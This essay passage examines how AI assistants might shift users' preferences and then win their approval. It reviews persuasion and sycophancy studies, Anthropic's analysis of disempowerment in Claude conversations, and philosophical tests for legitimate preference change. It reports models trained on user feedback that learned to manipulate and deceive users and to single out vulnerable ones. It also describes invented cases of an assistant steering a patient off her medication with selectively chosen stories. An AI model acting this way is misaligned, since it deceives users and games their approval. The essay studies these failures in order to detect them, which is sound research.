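These figures imply that quite a lot of people would change their answers between any two occasions. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. Two answers will differ when exactly one of them is unusual, so the chance of a switch is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent. For the most stable comparison it is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or about 11 per cent. A researcher who asked the harder question before and after a chat with an AI could therefore see nearly a third of people change their minds, even if the chat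 had no effect at all. (The true figure would be lower if a few very changeable people accounted for most of the inconsistency.)

Random switching of this kind goes in both directions, so it would not shift the average answer. An experiment with a comparison group can still show that an AI moved people on average. It is much harder to show whether an AI moved a particular person, which is what that person's helper would need to know.

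Some of the change was systematic. The rules that best predicted a person's choices differed more when more time passed between sessions, though the correlation was weak. Many of the more consistent participants relied increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have been working out what they thought, and Keswani and colleagues stress that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone. If practice at answering helps form a person's view, an assistant could influence its user just by asking the same sort of question every day.

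The study lasted only days, and its participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients. It measured what they chose, so when someone picked one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday, it doesn't show which answer they would stand by after seeing both side by side.

### Judgements that change in conversation with an AI

There is now good evidence that AI systems can move people's opinions on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand, practise for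 hours and earn bonuses of £1,000.

The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speeds and human-length messages, experts could match it after coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that support this explanation. Filling messages with facts made more difference than tailoring them to the individual or using a larger model, although one group found a clear benefit from matching messages to people's psychological profiles.

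Persuasion by information is harder to object to than a swapped slip of paper. Full-information theorists such as Brandt wanted people's desires to change in response to facts. But a speaker who can produce facts faster than the listener can check them also chooses which facts come up, much as the invented assistant steered its job-seekers using only accurate memories and comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI conversations were, not whether people who changed their minds would, on reflection, be grateful for what they learned or feel that the AI had overwhelmed them with information.

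Flattery gives a clearer link between influence and approval. AI researchers call a system *sycophantic* when it favours agreement or praise over accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study led from Stanford University, describes experiments in which people got advice about a conflict from either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict than those who used the other model, yet they trusted their model more, thought its responses were better and said they were more likely to use it again. One possible explanation is that, in an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

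Because there was a comparison group, ordinary inconsistency can't explain the difference. The same influence made people less conciliatory and raised their opinion of the adviser, which looks a lot like manufactured endorsement. But they may have liked the adviser just because it agreed with them, and might have rated it as highly even if their view of the quarrel hadn't changed. Endorsement is manufactured in the full sense only if people approve of the advice because it changed what they wanted. The experiments measured intentions, trust and approval, but they don't show whether people approved for that reason.

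#### One and a half million conversations

Unlike experiments with recruited participants, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary use, drawing on 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers work at Anthropic (which makes Claude), the University of Toronto and a research group called ACS. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations. On a test set, the main classifier came within one level of a human rater more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a fairly loose standard because the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe", and the researchers themselves say that the figures are not precise estimates.

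The researchers were looking for *disempowerment*. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's authentic values are, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the *potential* for disempowerment, such as those where Claude confirmed a delusion or the user let Claude decide who was in the right.

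Severe potential was rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations. Milder cases were concentrated in personal matters, and about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. Users were seldom passive. They usually asked for the verdict or the script, and in conversations involving distorted beliefs they typically sought confirmation, got it and built on it.

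In a much smaller number of conversations, there were signs that the harm had actually happened. About 0.048 per cent, or some 720 conversations, showed people adopting false beliefs, and about 0.018 per cent, or some 270, showed them taking actions that didn't fit their values. The two groups looked back on it very differently. Summaries of the action cases describe people who sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Summaries of the belief cases describe people who had accepted elaborate conspiracy theories and had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of *them* expressed continued belief rather than regret. (The phrases in these summaries illustrate what users said and are not their exact words.)

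The people who regretted their messages still had the values that the messages conflicted with, so they could see that something was wrong. The believers were more like the converted Bob, because the influence had also changed the outlook they used to judge it. Their case is the closest example of manufactured endorsement in the evidence from ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues can call it a distortion even though the users were satisfied, because whether a conspiracy theory is true doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

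They have no such check on values. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in the same sample, but warn that this doesn't mean there were none. Their method detects a case only if the user recognizes the harm and mentions it in the same conversation, so it would miss someone whose values had changed completely and who was content with the new ones. The method also treats regret as a sign that an action went against the person's values. This is often sensible, but regret is also a judgement made at a particular time, and it can change. A woman who is horrified at ten o'clock by the message she sent at nine may be glad of it next week if it ends a miserable relationship.

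The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each kind of conversation with the share across all rated conversations.

| Kind of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average for all three |
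| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs of distorted value judgements | Well below average |
| Signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values | Well below average |

The low ratings in the last two rows are less informative than they look, because conversations were often put in those rows because the user expressed regret. The high ratings are more worrying, particularly for false beliefs. However, they cover whole conversations and come only from users who chose to rate them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A thumbs-up for being told what to do may also not result from influence. Sharma and colleagues point out that it might reflect a robust wish to defer, and a person can have such a wish even after thinking about it very carefully.

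Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated data over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers couldn't say why. New models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different set of people may have started leaving ratings.

### Systems that learn from approval

In Carroll and colleagues' model, some objectives give a system an incentive to influence the person who scores it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested whether real training would lead language models to act on that incentive. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for positive feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback.

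Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models also learned to identify and target them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer could easily miss this. If they read 50 conversations picked at random, the chance that none involved a vulnerable user would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. An average satisfaction score would help even less, because the manipulated users are satisfied.

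The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a system to influence the approver. It doesn't show how often this happens in commercial products, because Williams and Carroll deliberately chose a source of feedback that a model could exploit. The simulated users also couldn't act on a changed preference or come to regret it. Their feedback represented a thumbs-up, so the experiment studied approval rather than endorsement.

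A more recent test gave a less alarming result. Companies often train an assistant with a *preference model*, a separate AI that has learned from people's judgements to score answers by how much people tend to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether such a model would reward disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited such answers, for example by having the user ask Claude to settle a moral question. They generated 32 answers for each conversation and used another AI model to classify which were disempowering. They then selected the answer that a preference model scored highest from larger and larger batches. If the preference model tended to give disempowering answers higher scores, these would be selected more often as the batches grew, because there would be more of them to choose from.

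The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, seemed nearly indifferent to disempowerment, although it sometimes picked a disempowering answer when a better one was available. Training with an indifferent preference model will neither make a system take over people's decisions nor stop one that already does. The test used only one preference model and conversations designed to draw it toward disempowering answers. It also selected among finished answers without training anything, so it could not reveal tactics that a system might discover over many rounds of training.

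The two results are compatible because the approval came from different sources. Williams and Carroll's models learned directly from simulated users' reactions, whereas Anthropic's preference model had learned to weigh honesty and harmlessness too. In 2024, Williams and Carroll already saw growing interest in training assistants directly on user feedback. Training Claude on its users' ratings would replace a nearly neutral preference model with the judgment of users who gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had come to believe false things.

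## How could manufactured endorsement be detected or ruled out?

A developer who wants to train an assistant on its users' approval needs a way to discount approval that the assistant has manufactured. This requires distinguishing manufactured endorsement from endorsement that results from *legitimate preference change*, which is change produced in a way that gives no reason to discount the outcome. A check can fail by accepting manufactured endorsement or by rejecting endorsement that should count.

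Three cases show how the available checks perform. The first is one of the ninety students who wanted only to be drilled for an exam, and whose tutor got her to love reading. The second is Bob, who now believes the conspiracy theories that his assistant showed him. The third is a patient with bipolar disorder who is well on her medication but complains to an assistant that the drug makes her feel flat. The assistant has learned to agree with people, and for three months it tells her true stories about people who stopped treatment and flourished, without ever mentioning how often people relapse. She then stops taking the medication.

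All three are glad about what happened. Most people would accept the student's endorsement and discount the other two, although the patient could have reached the same decision legitimately after a frank talk with her doctor.

| Check | Bad influence that can pass | Good influence that can fail | Whose judgement or what standard it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would they disown the preference if they knew how it arose? | Bob's conversion, the patient's conversations | Teaching that a proud student resents | The changed person, and a standard for undistorted reflection |
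| Could they steer or stop the change? | Bob's conversion, the patient's conversations | Teaching that the student did not seek | The person at each step |
| Do they still approve once someone tells them what happened? | Bob's conversion | Teaching that a proud student resents | The changed person, and whoever writes the disclosure |
| Do they still approve after time away from the AI? | Bob's conversion, once it has taken hold | A new interest that still needs encouragement | The person some weeks later, in whatever company they keep |
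| Did they agree beforehand? | Influence whose effects they could not foresee | The student's education | The person before the change, and a standard of sound mind |

### How the preference came about

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman argues that a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how she acquired it would make her disown it. He imagines a revolutionary who remains devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, which she no longer remembers. His test is how she would feel about her devotion if she learned this, not how she would feel about the kidnapping. Someone can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave them.

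On Christman's account, a person disowns a trait only if she feels constricted by it, as if by an outside force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects. She can accept the trait ironically, without wholehearted approval, and still count as autonomous.

The student would probably pass this test easily, but Bob might too. If he learns that the assistant showed him the material because converts gave it higher scores, he may reply that the material is true, so it doesn't matter why he saw it. The patient may likewise say that the assistant was right about the side effects.

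Christman adds a condition that could exclude Bob. The reflection must not result from distorting factors that guarantee its outcome, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that gives people few chances to raise questions. He includes this to prevent a regress, in which the same manipulation controls both a choice and the person's review of it. Bob would fail the condition if his new beliefs made him dismiss every critic as part of the plot. But to apply it, a developer needs a standard for judging whether reflection is distorted that doesn't come from Bob, who thinks he is seeing clearly for the first time. The patient is harder to exclude, because her conversations made her decision more likely without guaranteeing it.

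*Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) examines a later version of Christman's theory, in which the test is whether a person who reflected at length under a variety of conditions could fit the trait into an acceptable story of their life. Quante objects that the requirement is ambiguous about how much alienation disqualifies a trait. If any alienation does, the test is about as demanding as the wholeheartedness it was meant to replace, and if only deep alienation does, the test is too weak. The weakness is the greater worry for anyone checking an AI system, since an assistant could leave its users uneasy about what they now want and still pass. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Christman's later book adds that people can count as autonomous on his account even if they never question their deepest commitments and couldn't revise them. This is sensible for devout believers, but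 it also lets Bob count as autonomous.

Quante would instead presume that people are autonomous unless there is a specific challenge, but a similar presumption didn't help the Russian's wife.

The philosopher Alfred Mele relies less on what the changed person thinks. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes Ann, who works at philosophy twelve hours a day because she loves it, and Beth, who is equally gifted but cares more about other things. Beth's dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth examines her new values and fully approves of them. Mele denies that she holds them autonomously, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and she cannot shed them. She would still not hold them autonomously if she learned of the brainwashing and was grateful for it.

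Mele's test would catch Rawls's psychiatrist, but it is less useful against an assistant that persuades people by talking to them. Bob thought about what he saw and the patient weighed the stories she heard, so both used the capacities that Beth's brainwashers bypassed. One could argue that a biased selection of facts also bypasses people's judgement. But the tutor chose her poems to produce an effect too, so anyone making this argument would have to explain which kinds of selection bypass judgement.

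### Who controlled the change

Nora Ammann looks at how much control people had while their values were changing. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that protected the students from every influence on their values would therefore fail them by preventing legitimate changes too.

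Ammann's provisional test is how far people determine a change in their preferences for themselves, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She compares a man who suspects he is missing something in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it with a woman who loves jazz because a cult used drugs and psychological techniques on its members. Since both have the same love of jazz, the difference must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann also considers someone who becomes obsessed with jazz through videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting. She finds this case mixed because nobody coerced the viewer, but the viewer never went looking for jazz and the company's commercial interests influenced the recommendations.

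The student is more like that viewer than like the man at the concerts, because she didn't set out to love reading and her tutor planned the change. The patient seems to have had more control, since she raised the subject herself, asked further questions and could have closed the app at any time. In that respect she resembles the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues considered at risk. A test of self-determination could therefore rank the patient's change above the student's.

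The freedom to stop is also worth less if the influence removes the wish to stop. By his tenth video, Bob may be free to turn it off but no longer want to. If each video changes him a little, it also influences his choice to watch the next one. Conversely, some worthwhile changes can't be reversed once they have begun. Parents can't change their minds halfway through having a child, but that doesn't make their new values illegitimate.

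### Telling people what happened

A developer can put Christman's hypothetical question to actual users by telling them what the system did and asking whether they still approve. The patient would need to know which stories the assistant chose, what it left out about relapse, and that its training rewarded agreement. She might well reconsider, because the missing information is relevant to her decision. Disclosure is most useful in cases like hers, where the influence depended on hiding something the person would have cared about.

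People sometimes keep a view even after learning that it had no basis. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. Even after the experimenters told them the scores were invented, participants with high scores rated their own ability more highly than those with low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which explained how such impressions persist, generally corrected their view of themselves. Someone who discloses an AI's influence may therefore have to explain how influence persists, as well as what the AI did.

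An endorsement that survives disclosure is only weak evidence of legitimacy. Suppose half of all endorsements are manufactured, and 95 per cent of the legitimate ones and 70 per cent of the manufactured ones survive. An endorsement that survives then still has a 42 per cent chance of being manufactured (0.70 ÷ 1.65), while one that collapses has an 86 per cent chance (0.30 ÷ 0.35). These rates are invented, but whenever most manufactured endorsements survive, developers will learn more from an endorsement that collapses than from one that survives.

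A collapse in endorsement can mislead too. The student might be so annoyed by her tutor's plan that she gives up reading out of pride. Christman describes a woman who tells her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the announcement may unsettle them both. Asking people to review what they love can unsettle them in a similar way, so a developer shouldn't assume that the review leaves their attitudes unchanged.

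Whoever writes the disclosure also has to choose what goes in it. If the assistant writes it, the assistant gets another opportunity to steer.

### Two weeks without the assistant

Researchers could remove the influence for a while, rather than explain it, and ask people again. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, showed that such a trial is practical. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those from other devices.

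After two weeks without AI, participants were about a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the comparison group, and they reported seeing more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial. Some participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The trial did not measure whether people still endorsed decisions they had made with an assistant's help. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported stronger feelings of autonomy, but a person can feel autonomous without reconsidering any particular preference.

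A researcher could adapt the design to test endorsement by recruiting people who had recently made a personal decision, such as leaving a job, with an assistant's help, and asking how firmly they stood by it. Half would give up AI for two weeks and half for a day, then everyone would answer the same questions again. The one-day group is essential for comparison because people often change such answers even when nobody has influenced them. If 80 per cent of the one-day group still stood by their decisions and only 65 per cent of the two-week group did, continued contact with an assistant was probably sustaining some of the endorsements.

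She would have to keep more people in the study. In the original trial, 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, against 74 per cent of the one-day group. Suppose the new study had the same completion rates, and 80 per cent of those who finished in each group stood by their decisions. Depending on what the missing people thought, the true share could be as much as 16 points lower in the two-week group than in the one-day group, or as much as 23 points higher. These are the most extreme possibilities, but even a much narrower range could hide the effect she was looking for.

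Compliance is also a problem. Of those in the two-week group who finished, 81 per cent fully complied, and the researchers relied on participants to report any use of other assistants on a phone. Everyone in the trial had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and the people an assistant influences most may be the least willing to do that.

The larger limitation is that time away reveals only endorsement that depends on continued contact with the assistant. Once converted, Bob may hold his beliefs for years without any help, especially if he has found friends who share them. By contrast, the student's interest in reading might fade after two weeks without her tutor, as new interests often do, even though she acquired it legitimately.

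People are also influenced by other things when they live without AI. Zhao and colleagues found that going without AI changed how much time people spent with others, so someone who reversed a decision might have done so because she was less lonely or because her sister disagreed with it. Talking to her sister might be exactly what the patient needs. But if researchers ask her two weeks after she has stopped her medication, she may be becoming ill, so they would have to arrange the break before she acts on her decision.

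### Agreeing in advance

People with bipolar disorder have their own reasons to consider which of their future judgements others should follow. In a *self-binding directive*, someone consents in advance to involuntary treatment during a future mental health crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person writes it with their treatment team and can't revoke it during the kind of crisis it covers. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives, but German law does not. Unlike Margo's dementia directive, a self-binding directive covers an episode from which the person can expect to recover, so the self who signed it can usually judge the result afterwards.

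*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 932 people in the UK who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Respondents were asked whether a person's advance plan should be respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Seventy-seven per cent thought this was definitely or probably a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against it.

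The researchers analysed the reasons 565 of these people gave. Of the 463 who favoured the directives, 89 per cent said illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 65 who opposed them, 40 per cent thought their judgement when unwell could still be valid.

This is unusually direct evidence that people can choose between their earlier and later selves. Many respondents had been through the change more than once, and about a third of those who gave reasons had been detained in hospital, so their support for a directive rests on more than a guess about what they would be like in future. But only about 5.6 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey or its version for carers, so those with strong views may be overrepresented. The question also began by saying that some people think such statements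 are a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. And it asked about the idea in general, so the answers can't show how respondents would feel while clinicians were overruling them.

A directive also depends on someone's judgement that the crisis has begun. Gergel and colleagues say the main worry is how to be sure a person has lost the capacity to decide, because the directives are meant to allow treatment early in an episode. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the arguments in 50 articles. According to King's College London, the researchers want pilot projects with safeguards that include capacity assessments and independent review. The signer's earlier preference therefore prevails over the later one only when someone else finds the signer unfit to decide.

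The patient was not in a crisis when her assistant persuaded her to change her mind, so a self-binding directive would not have applied. But while she was content with her treatment, she could have told the assistant never to argue against it. That would require much less justification than forced treatment, because it would restrict only the assistant. She could still stop her medication and hear the case for stopping from her doctor. She might also have arranged in advance that cancelling the instruction would require a delay of a few weeks or a talk with a friend.

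Advance consent works less well for the other two. Like giving the starting self a veto, it would let a believer ban corrections and let the student refuse lessons whose value she couldn't yet see. Bob might also agree to let an assistant "challenge his assumptions" with no idea where that would lead. Requiring approval both before and after would catch more manufactured endorsement, but it comes close to requiring every reachable self to approve, a rule that seldom lets an assistant do anything.

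### Standards for the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely less on anyone's endorsement. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. It would recognize that it may be wrong about what someone wants, help them make an informed choice without pretending to know the answer when the choice is hard, and leave room for their values to grow.

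They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When people compare a chatbot's answers during training, they usually judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, not just which ones they like. On this view, their ratings are evidence about a standard, so the developer has less reason to treat approval as the goal.

The approach handles Bob well. If an assistant's role requires it to be truthful about matters of fact, it isn't allowed to convert him, even if he would be grateful. Similarly, an assistant that discusses stopping medication should mention the risk of relapse. The student's case depends on how we describe the assistant's job. A literature teacher is supposed to change what her students care about, but perhaps an exam coach isn't, and an assistant can be both in one conversation.

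Standards for a role can also be wrong. Many doctors once thought they ought to hide a terminal diagnosis from the patient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that social norms can be oppressive, but they still need a way to tell acceptable changes in values from unacceptable ones, and they cite Ammann for this. Negotiation doesn't provide one by itself. It would at least make people argue openly about which changes are acceptable before an assistant could influence the particular user, although assistants may already have influenced the negotiators.

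Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude publishes a standard of this sort, which counts reliance on the assistant as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This example suggests that the relevant self is the current user, reflecting on aims they already have. That seems right in the coding case, but it is less helpful with Bob after he has converted, because on reflection he would endorse relying on the assistant for more of the same.

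The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, which is a form of the disclosure test applied beforehand. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts. This rule restricts the assistant's conduct regardless of which of a user's selves would approve. But training on ratings could lead an assistant to steer the patient even if it had no agenda.

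### Limits on the change itself

Kanwal and Tran would regulate how a system changes people, and one of their limits does not depend on endorsement at all. It concerns factual beliefs that influence what someone wants:

E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ)

Here b is such a belief and ℰ(b) measures how far it is from the evidence. The expected error must not grow from one step to the next.

Suppose that, on the evidence, the patient has a 60 per cent chance of relapse within a year if she stops her medication. She estimates the chance at 50 per cent before the conversations and 20 per cent afterwards. If ℰ is the squared difference, her error has risen from 0.01 to 0.16. The assistant has broken the rule even though every story it told was true, and we can establish this without asking whether she is glad. Bob's conversion also breaks the rule, but the student's lessons don't unless they left her with false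 beliefs.

The limit gives the expected answer in all three cases, but only because Bob and the patient were misled about facts. Kanwal and Tran apply it to factual error, not moral disagreement. An assistant could persuade the job-seekers to value security over enjoyable work while leaving them with accurate beliefs about both. The limit can also be too strict, since a chemistry teacher who begins with a simplified model of the atom may give her pupils a false belief that they need for a term. A developer would also have to find out what users believe and have evidence reliable enough to correct them. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where such evidence is limited.

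For changes in values, they return to capping the system's influence and asking whether the person endorses the outcome. They suggest that a designer could assess endorsement over a period instead of only at the end, which would make it harder for a system to succeed by pleasing someone on the last day. This would do little about early influence, because if an assistant changed a user's values after the first of twelve monthly assessments, the other eleven would reflect the changed values.

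Kanwal and Tran also think requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. An assistant that spends three months talking to a patient about her treatment would then need stronger safeguards than a search engine that answers one question about her medication.
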